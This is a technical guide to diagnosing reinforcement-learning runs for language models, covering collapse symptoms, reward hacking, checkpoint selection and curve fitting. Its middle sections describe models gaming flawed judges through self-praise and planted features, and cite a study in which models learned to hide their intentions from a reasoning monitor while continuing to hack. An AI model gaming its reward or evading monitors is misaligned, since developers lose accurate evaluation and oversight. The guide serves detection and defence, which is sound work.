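- The spread of rewards within groups fell to zero while the average reward did not, usually over steps 30 to 80. The remedy is a better mix of easy and hard problems or larger groups.
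- A run trained stably for about 80 steps and then collapsed, because the learning rate stayed at its peak while entropy slowly fell. A gradually declining learning rate fixed this.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, the clipped share rose towards 1 and the gradients overflowed in fewer than 50 steps. About 10 percent of the experts had changed at each update, which made the token ratios meaningless. Verma suggests GSPO or a lower learning rate.

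Another entry describes a GSPO run in which the loss became "not a number" on the first step and the gradient norm reached about a million. Verma blames a clipping range of 0.2 copied from GRPO, when GSPO needs about 0.0003. That range is wrong for GSPO, but it may not fully explain the failure, because the ratios should all be 1 at the first update, so clipping has no effect at any setting.

### From symptom to first check

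Several of these symptoms have more than one cause, so the table lists the most likely cause of each and an easy test for it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss of 0, normal gradient norm, many mixed groups | Ordinary GRPO | Whether the reward is rising |
| Policy loss of 0, gradient norm near 0, almost no mixed groups | No advantages left | Whether the groups are all wrong or all correct |
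| Entropy falls steeply | The policy is repeating itself | The answers in one group, then the upper clipping limit |
| Entropy rises sharply and reward falls | Updates favour unlikely tokens | The clipping range, learning rate and age of the data |
| Mismatch grows while reward looks normal | Low precision, changing experts or distorted token weights | The same answers and weights in both programs |
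| Effective sample size falls towards 1 | Stale data | The age and length of the answers with the largest weights |
| Clipped share jumps | Ratios far from 1, or a clipping range meant for another method | Whether the ratios are 1 at the first update on a batch |
| Answer length surges | Longer reasoning, or repetition | The share of answers cut off, then mismatch |
| Gradient norm spikes | A few answers dominate the update | The largest ratios and advantages in that batch |
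| KL to the reference model jumps while reward rises | Possible reward hacking | A sample of answers and a held-out evaluation |
| Loss is "not a number" on the first step | A wrong setting or numerical overflow | The clipping range, learning rate and number format |

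## Detecting reward hacking when every curve looks healthy

A run that collapses usually disturbs at least one logged quantity, such as entropy, answer length or the gradient norm. Reward hacking may disturb none of them, because the gradient is correct for the proxy reward. The policy produces answers that raise that reward without being better, and training makes those answers more common, so the reward curve climbs.

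Suppose a language model judges answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and wrongly adds 0.5 for self-praise. In a group of eight, four answers deserve 0.6 and receive 0.6. The other four deserve only 0.4 but receive 0.9 because they contain self-praise. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so GRPO gives the better answers an advantage of −1 and the worse ones +1. If training continues until every answer resembles the worse ones, the mean reward rises from 0.75 to 0.9 while the mean quality falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The policy loss is 0 at the first update on every batch, as it would be in a good run. Entropy can also stay level, since self-praise can be worded in many ways.

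To notice the problem, an engineer needs information that the reward doesn't contain. Detection methods differ mainly in where they get it.

### How proxy and true reward separate

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its score served as the true reward, and they could compute it as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

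The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This formula peaks at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to zero at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$. By the time the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak, the policy has therefore lost its whole gain. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy reward out of $n$, the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, and the gain is gone at four times the peak KL divergence.

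Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Something else must cause the fall, such as answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

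A KL penalty did not solve the problem. In these experiments, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

For example, suppose the reference model ends 1 percent of its answers with self-praise, and the trained policy always does so but otherwise writes as before. The KL divergence is $\ln 100 = 4.6$ for a whole answer, or 0.009 per token for an answer of 500 tokens. Using a perfect judge to pick the best of about 270 answers would produce the same KL divergence, so its value doesn't distinguish this useless change from a useful one.

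Later work relates the possible gain to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit. With $p = 1$, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 11.0 for 30,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 10 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted shape fitted the results closely. An engineer could use this prediction to choose a KL budget, but reward hacking can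 occur well within that budget.

### Planting a known flaw in the judge

In ordinary training there is no gold reward, so nobody knows exactly when hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created runs where the start of hacking is known in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria, which makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks that no program can check. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades normally and gives the clean reward, and the other adds 0.5 when it detects a single planted feature.

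The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. It did not do so with blessing phrases in the instruction task or with fixed structure in the health task, possibly because it rarely produced those features there.

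Wang and colleagues identify the onset of hacking from two signals, each averaged over five steps. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward. It equals half the share of answers with the planted feature, so a gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20 percent of answers. The other signal is the share of answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. Onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent, and took the most common result.

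| Task and planted feature | Onset step | Range over thresholds | Early odds ratio | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
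| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio helps explain why the onset varies so much. It compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the ratio is above 1, the feature was more common in good answers, so ordinary training reinforces it along with them and the policy soon discovers the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy discovered it last. There were only six runs, but the pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of them.

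How fast a hack spreads once it appears seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed structure in 66 percent of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95 percent. The fixed structure also spread much more slowly than the other features, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of the answers.

In a blinded audit, five of the authors labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs. They knew which feature to look for but not the training step or the reward, and they marked the feature as absent, emerging or dominant in each answer. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. People can therefore recognise these hacks consistently once they know what to look for. But this agreement doesn't confirm the exact onset step, and readers in a real run would not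 have a definition of the feature.

Hacking also did lasting damage. On a health benchmark, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 points, down from 42.8 before training, while the model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4. An outside benchmark doesn't always reveal such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 10.5 points, against 8.5 for the one trained without a planted flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same habits.

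### Finding the onset in the logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the onset of reward hacking without seeing the clean reward. Their detector, RHDA, is an agent that reads the logged prompts, answers, criteria and total rewards. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what changed, measures the change with short programs, and narrows down the step where it began.

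The best version was off by 120 steps in total over the six runs. The fixed-structure run accounts for 82 of those steps, and its onset is uncertain by 142 steps. A general coding agent built on the same language model was off by 198 steps, so the specialised procedure appears to help.

A simpler monitor read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 points in a run. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help. If a fifth of all answers contain the hack, a random sample of three will include no hacked answers 51 percent of the time. A hacked answer can also look harmless on its own, and the pattern becomes obvious only in comparison with earlier answers.

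These error figures come from applying the detector to complete logs of finished runs. A live detector would have only the early part of the log. All six runs contained hacking, so the figures don't include a false-alarm rate.

### A hack that nobody planted

The run from the previous section whose policy loss became exactly 0 was the last of five training rounds in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the current model searched for information, wrote grading criteria for every question, and then trained on rewards from a judge that applied those criteria. The researchers recommend two or three rounds, but they continued past that with a 30-billion-parameter model to see what would happen.

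| Round | Internal reward | Outside benchmarks | Polarisation | KL at end | Entropy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.096 | 0.310 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.249 | 0.066 | 1.17 |

Round 4 had the highest reward and the lowest KL divergence, with entropy and the gradient norm close to those of round 3. But the model wrote fluent answers that were barely related to the question, and its results on two of the three outside benchmarks fell by 88 percent. The internal reward may have risen partly because the criteria became easier, since the model rewrote them in every round.

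The KL divergence was misleading because the software measured it from the model at the start of each round, so it didn't show how far the model had moved over all the rounds. For example, if four rounds each shift the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by 0.5 in the same direction, the KL divergence is 0.125 for each round but 2.0 between the original distribution and the final one.

Polarisation gave an earlier warning. It is the share of answers with a reward of either 0 or at least 0.99. If $P_n$ is its value in round $n$, the proposed rule is to stop when

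$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1}).$$

The rule would have stopped training after round 3, one round before the outside results fell. An engineer who ignored this warning would not have received another after round 4, because the threshold had risen to 0.39 by then.

The researchers checked the rule only in hindsight. They report that it also worked for a 14-billion-parameter model, but polarisation rose only from 0.026 to about 0.06, well below 0.15, so the rule as stated would not have fired. The rule is also useless when rewards are only 0 or 1, because polarisation is then always 1. Even with finer rewards, polarisation will also rise when a model learns to meet every criterion without hacking the reward.

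### Predicting the onset before training

An engineer who knows that an environment has a loophole may want to know how long training can continue before the policy exploits it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack the reward. CHERRL defines onset at an earlier stage, so step counts from the two studies are not comparable.

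In one study, the programming problems had two loopholes: the model could write its own version of the function that tests its solution, or memorise the expected outputs of visible examples. Across 325 training runs, a policy that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected when onset occurred.

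The initial rate of hacking isn't enough, because the strength of reinforcement also depends on how often the policy solves the problem honestly. Suppose a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution. If the policy solves a problem honestly 80 percent of the time and hacks it 5 percent of the time, the mean reward is 0.85, and a hacked answer has a GRPO advantage of 0.42. If it solves a harder problem honestly 5 percent of the time and hacks it 1 percent of the time, the advantage is 3.96. Each hacked answer to the harder problem is reinforced more than nine times as strongly because honest solutions are rarer. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their finding that hacking started earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard.

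More answers per problem also led to earlier hacking. If each answer has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a hack, the chance that at least one does is 8 percent with 16 answers and 27 percent with 64.

The SimHack simulator leaves out the neural network. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hacked answer and any other answer. At each step, it samples answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems according to the rewards. It estimates the size of these adjustments from a few real runs, including how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others.

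Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset of hacking for eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The error in the median onset was 11.3 percent, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, presumably because the onset varies so much between runs. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the same problems, and the onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings.

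SimHack needs rehearsal runs on the same set of problems and an existing detector for the hack, so it can't predict a loophole that nobody has noticed.

### Testing the judge and reading activations

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes evaluator stress tests, which look for flaws in the judge during training. Each test alters the policy's answers in controlled ways and measures how the reward changes. Some alterations change only the formatting, while others damage the content. If removing the headings lowers the reward by 0.30 but replacing a correct fact with a false one lowers it by only 0.02, much of the reward comes from the headings. The test finds only flaws that its alterations affect, so removing headings would not reveal a bonus for self-praise.

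Shihab, Akter and Sharma, who proposed these tests, had earlier studied six other detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). They applied them to video games, simulated robots and other small environments. Judged against expert labels for 2,156 episodes, 78.4 percent of the alarms were correct, and the detectors found 81.7 percent of the hacks. Some of these detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is unavailable in most language-model training.

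The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common hacking is. Consider a detector that finds 82 percent of hacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of honest answers. If a fifth of the answers are hacks, 80 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 percent are hacks, as might happen early in a run, 14 percent of its alarms are correct. An engineer should therefore watch for a rise in the alarm rate and read the flagged answers before acting on them.

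A monitor can also use the policy's activations, the values a network computes as it writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They compressed the activations into a smaller set of features and trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart. Their monitor averages the classifiers' estimates over the tokens and the last four layers and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

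They then tested the monitor on new versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5 to 90 percent hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the correct labels. They scored the monitor by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks found and is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixed versions and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the versions fine-tuned only on hacking examples.

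Wilhelm and colleagues don't report missed hacks and false alarms separately. An F1 of 0.76 could mean that no hacks were missed but only 61 percent of the alarms were correct, or that there were no false alarms but 39 percent of the hacks were missed. Their F1 of 1.00 for the versions without hacking data is little evidence about missed hacks, because there should have been almost none to find.

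The study used one dataset of hacks and only small models. The classifiers learned to recognise which version of a model was writing, which is not quite the same as recognising a hacked answer. A policy that discovers a new hack during reinforcement learning may have different activations. The method's advantage is that it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

### What each method needs and would miss

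| What the engineer needs | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted second reward or outside benchmark | Proxy reward rising without real improvement | Flaws that both measures share, and harm outside the tested tasks |
| A person or language model to read samples | New habits, even ones that nobody predicted | Rare hacks, and errors that the reader can't recognise |
| Only the rewards, on a fine scale | Polarisation | Hacks that raise rewards without pushing them to the extremes |
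| Controlled alterations of answers | A judge that rewards form over content | Flaws that no alteration touches |
| Activations and labelled examples | Hacks similar to the examples, while the model writes | Unfamiliar hacks |
| Rehearsal runs and a working hack detector | When a known hack will take over | Hacks that the detector doesn't label |

Most published error rates come from hacks that researchers planted or already knew about. The survey compares unknown hacks to undiscovered security holes, and warns that developers who tune detectors on a fixed set of old hacks may miss new ones. An outside benchmark and a reader who compares early answers with late ones are more useful against unknown hacks, because neither requires a description of the hack in advance. In the five-round experiment, the outside benchmarks exposed the failure even though nobody had predicted its form.

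### When a detector becomes part of the reward

If a penalty is subtracted from the reward whenever a detector raises an alarm, the alarm rate may stop tracking how often the model hacks. Suppose honest answers earn 0.6 and hacked ones earn 1.0. The detector catches an open form of the hack, which makes up 10 percent of answers, but misses a disguised form, which makes up 1 percent. With a penalty of 1 per alarm, open hacks earn 0, while disguised ones still earn 1.0, the highest reward available. Training can then raise the share of hacked answers from 11 percent towards 100 percent while the alarm rate falls from 10 percent to 0.

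The survey describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read coding models' written reasoning detected hacks better than one that saw only their actions. When the researchers added the monitor to training, the models learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to hack.

Changes in a model's activations can also lower the alarm rate without any reduction in hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a run with a penalty based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The policy never hacked the reward, so every alarm was false, yet the alarms had almost disappeared by step 400 because the model's internal representations had drifted. The paper therefore recommends tracking this drift even when the answers look fine. An engineer can also run the probe on a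 fixed set of known hacks at each checkpoint to see whether it still detects them.

The simplest precaution is to keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that training doesn't reward the policy for evading it. The hack still increases the reward, so engineers have to respond to an alarm by repairing the reward or the environment. These repairs can also favor hacks that the detector misses, though less strongly than training against the detector would. If engineers keep changing the reward until the alarms stop, they may end up with such a hack, so they need another detector that they didn't use to guide the repairs.

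Engineers can also rotate judges or retrain the reward model, which gives the policy less time to exploit any one flaw. The survey reports that repeated retraining reduces overoptimisation only with certain choices of data and update method. Rotation fails if the judges share a flaw, as the Arena-Hard result suggests they can.

Reading samples remains necessary because a reader can notice problems that no detector was built to catch. The best place to start is with the highest-reward answers, read alongside answers to the same prompts from early in the run. A random sample is also needed, and rarer hacks require a larger one. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example, a reader needs 14 answers if the hack appears in 20 percent of all answers, and 299 if it appears in 1 percent.

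## Choosing checkpoints, stopping and comparing runs

Training software often acts on the loss automatically. It can lower the learning rate when the loss stops falling, end the run after a set number of steps without improvement, and restore the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest loss. These rules suit an ordinary held-out loss, but with a surrogate loss they can discard useful training or cut it short. If a GRPO loss starts at 0 and rises with its KL term, the checkpoint with the lowest loss is the untrained model. If the logged loss stays at 0, the software keeps cutting the learning rate and then ends the run, even if the policy is improving quickly.

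### A run steered by a pseudo-loss

In decision-focused learning, engineers train a network to produce outputs that lead to good decisions. Krame Kadurha, Zocca and Bhulai (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs*, used it to schedule repairs in a power grid. The network gives each failed component a priority $\eta$, and the operator repairs the component if $\eta$ is positive. To produce the training labels, a solver finds the cheapest repairs in hindsight for simulated failure histories.

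The true objective is the Fenchel–Young loss. Its gradient is $\hat r - r^*$, where $r^*$ is the label (1 for repair, 0 for no repair) and $\hat r$ is the average decision after adding random noise to the priorities. The gradient is easy to estimate, but with a limited repair budget the value has no simple formula. The software therefore minimises a pseudo-loss with the same gradient, summed over components:

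$$\big(\mathrm{sg}(\hat r) - r^*\big)\,\eta.$$

Krame Kadurha and colleagues state that the value of this surrogate loss can be negative, or zero when the decision doesn't match the label. Suppose that repairing a component is best in 80 percent of the simulated histories. Without a budget and with noise of scale 1, $\hat r = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, so the best priority is $\eta \approx 1.39$, which gives $\hat r = 0.8$.

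| Priority $\eta$ | Average decision $\hat r$ | Fenchel–Young loss | Pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.113 | +0.531 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.551 | −0.093 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.649 | +0.458 |

The pseudo-loss is 0 both at the best priority and at a priority of 0, and it is lowest about halfway between them. Software that restores the checkpoint with the lowest pseudo-loss would choose a priority of 0.64.

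The software in this project halved the learning rate after 200 passes through the data without a lower validation pseudo-loss, stopped after 330, and restored the weights with the lowest pseudo-loss. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that training could have gone differently under the true loss.

In the example the mistake is harmless, because 0.64 and 1.39 both lead to a repair. But suppose the operator later has money for either one large repair or two small ones, and picks the option with the highest total priority. If the large repair was best in 99 percent of histories and each small one in 80 percent, the correct priorities are 4.60 and 1.39, so the operator should choose the large repair over the two small ones, which total 2.78. At the lowest pseudo-loss, the priorities would be 1.23 and 0.64, and the operator would choose the two small repairs because their total of 1.28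 exceeds 1.23.

The trained policies still performed well. On a small network whose exact optimum is known, they cost 1.7 percent more than the optimum without a budget and 1.8 percent more with one. These results don't show whether choosing the checkpoint by its true loss would have given a better one.

The researchers could have used better measures of progress. Without a budget, the true loss is a constant times ordinary cross-entropy, which is easy to log. With a budget, they could have run each checkpoint on held-out failure histories and added up the costs. One history takes about 30 milliseconds on the small network, so 500 would take about 15 seconds. The researchers ran this kind of test after training, but they also used its 500 histories to choose the size of the training set, which makes the reported costs slightly too low.

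### How large a difference must be to count

A held-out evaluation measures what engineers care about, but it is noisy. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of all questions of some kind, its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points for 36 questions and 2.2 points for 500.

The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the errors of both. If the checkpoints are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt 2$ times that of either score. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error.

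| Questions | Standard error of one result | Difference needed, separate questions | Difference needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The last column assumes that on 20 percent of the questions, one checkpoint succeeds and the other fails. Using the same questions for both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise because a hard question lowers both scores and cancels in the difference. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, checkpoint A alone solves 60 and checkpoint B alone solves 40, so A leads by 4 points. McNemar's test uses only these 100 questions and compares the 60 to 40 split with what coin flips would produce. The lead of 20 questions is 2.0 times the standard error of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which just reaches the usual threshold for significance. On separate questions,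 a 4-point lead would be only 1.3 standard errors.

Verma recommends using 500 questions to choose checkpoints and says this is enough to detect a 5-point gap, because the 95 percent range for a single result is ±4.4 points. A 5-point gap is too small to detect between two results on separate sets of questions, though it is usually large enough when both results come from the same questions.

The recommendation came from a mistake in Verma's project, which trained a language model to search for information before answering. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on TriviaQA and 41.7 percent on Natural Questions. With 500 questions per dataset, its scores fell to 55.6 and 35.0 percent, and the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints changed. Both drops are less than 1.4 standard errors of the small test, so neither is surprising.

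The same version of the training recipe remained the best of the five. Its overall accuracy is still uncertain, because one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset gave 30.8 percent and a later one gave 23.1 percent. The gap is unlikely to be noise, so the evaluation procedure probably differed. Verma warns that the maximum answer length, the rules for extracting the final answer and the sampling settings can all change the same model's score. Engineers should therefore evaluate every checkpoint and the untrained baseline with the same script.

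Picking the best of many results also overstates how good the winner is. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, which is 15.6 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.2 with 500. The effect is smaller if all checkpoints answer the same questions, because their errors are partly shared. Testing the winner on a second set of questions, not used to choose it, gives an unbiased estimate of its score.

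Evaluation also takes computing time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) held back 1,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps. Each evaluation therefore used 16,000 answers, while 100 steps of training used 76,800, so evaluation added 21 percent to the sampling. One answer per problem would have added 1.3 percent. Extra answers average out luck in sampling, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of problems.

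### Problems learned and forgotten

A model's abilities can change a lot while its accuracy stays flat. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a reward based on fixed rules for checking answers. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off much earlier, at around step 140 according to one passage of the paper and step 300 according to another. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on the training problems.

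One study compared pairs of checkpoints and counted the problems that only the later one solved (learned) and those that only the earlier one solved (forgotten). The change in the number of solved problems is the first count minus the second, so the total stays the same if a model learns 4 of 30 problems and forgets 4 others. Between checkpoints, the model often forgot more than 10 percent of the problems and sometimes as many as 35 percent. Early in training it learned more problems than it forgot, but later it forgot about as many as it learned.

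Some of this forgetting may be chance. The researchers sampled 32 answers per problem. Suppose a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is correct, and a model gets a certain problem right in 3 percent of attempts. The model then solves it in 62 percent of evaluations. If the same checkpoint is evaluated twice, there is a 23 percent chance that it solves the problem the first time but not the second, so the problem counts as forgotten. An engineer who uses this measure should evaluate one checkpoint twice to find out how much forgetting appears without any training.

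Waiting for signs of collapse would not have helped choose a checkpoint here. The gradient norm surged only after about step 600, and the run collapsed near step 750, hundreds of steps after accuracy had peaked.

The paper's remedy is to stop every 200 steps, collect correct answers to hard problems, fine-tune the starting model on them, and restart reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. With a similar amount of computation, this raised accuracy on AIME from 31.0 to 37.6 percent and on three other benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The AIME gain is the least reliable, because the researchers also used AIME to choose the checkpoints.

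The best checkpoint also depends on how people will use the model. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, so pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer. On the MATH benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 24.7 to 56.8 percent but lowered pass@32 from 76.0 to 70.2 percent. The trained model is therefore better for someone who needs one answer, while the original is better for someone who can generate 32 answers and check them all.

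Sampling only $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@$k$. Verma recommends sampling a larger number $n$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 0.77. The same 16 answers also give pass@1, which is 0.125.

Training doesn't always reduce pass@$k$. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on a planning task called BoxNet, where pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On most of the mathematics tests, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell.

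### Fixing the rules before comparing runs

Which of two runs is better can depend on the measure. Verma compared several ways of stabilising a mixture-of-experts model. A combined method called COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40. GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, but COMBO never finished its 100 steps. An engineer who picks the measure after seeing such results can justify choosing either method. Verma advises choosing the measure and the computing budget before the runs start, and relying on held-out accuracy rather than training reward.

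Entropy can help detect problems within a run, but it is a poor basis for comparing runs. Khatri and colleagues trained two models with different batch sizes and found nearly identical entropy at every step, although the model trained with larger batches did much better on outside tests.

Repeating a run with a different random seed also changes the result, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. Verma accepts a single run as evidence about speed, where many measurements within the run limit the error, but not as evidence of a 2-point gain in accuracy. With only one run per recipe, a paired test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that the recipe behind it is better.

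### Fitting a curve to held-out success

In pretraining, engineers extend a loss curve to predict how a longer run would turn out. Khatri and colleagues did the same for reinforcement learning with the held-out pass rate, the average share of correct answers. Their recipe, ScaleRL, uses a surrogate loss with a stop-gradient, so its loss curve would be no use for this. They fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

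where $C$ is the computation so far and $R_0$ the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave values of the ceiling $A$ within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

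These forecasts are easier than the amounts of computation suggest. The fit for the 8-billion-parameter run has $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. By this formula, the model had made 93 percent of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent after 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most 3 percentage points. For the mixture-of-experts model, the forecast covered a gain of at most 6 points, so it was a somewhat harder test.

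The shape of the fitted curve still matters. A power law fitted to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

An engineer who compares two runs early may drop the one that would eventually score higher. Fitting a curve to each run's pass rate can prevent this mistake. With answers of up to about 14,000 tokens, ScaleRL's fitted pass rate had a ceiling of 0.610, and the run made half of its gain in 2,542 GPU-hours. With 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was 0.645, but half of the gain took 11,272 GPU-hours. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30, the curves give 0.59 for the shorter limit and 0.45 for the longer one after 10,000 GPU-hours, but 0.61 and 0.63 after 50,000.

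The curve also helps decide when to stop. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the 8-billion-parameter model could gain at most another 1.5 points, however long the run continued.

### Where the fitted curves fail

The formula assumes that training stays stable. A GRPO recipe in the same study stopped following the formula's curve after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when the share of answers cut off at the length limit was rising. Runs with the usual batch size typically became unstable when this share reached 10 to 15 percent. In the stable 8-billion-parameter runs, it mostly stayed below 5 percent.

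The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the held-out pass rate kept rising after results on outside tests had stalled. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee progress on other tasks.

Cheng and colleagues tested predictions on outside tasks in October 2026. They fitted the formula above, and a simpler one in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount, to the first 200 steps of two runs. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, because the S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint when plotted against the logarithm of computation.

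The two formulas gave different predictions only for the later steps. There, the run trained on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. If a run is still on the straight part of the curve, its results contain little information about the ceiling, so an engineer shouldn't use an estimate of $A$ to decide when to stop.

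### Which measure answers which question

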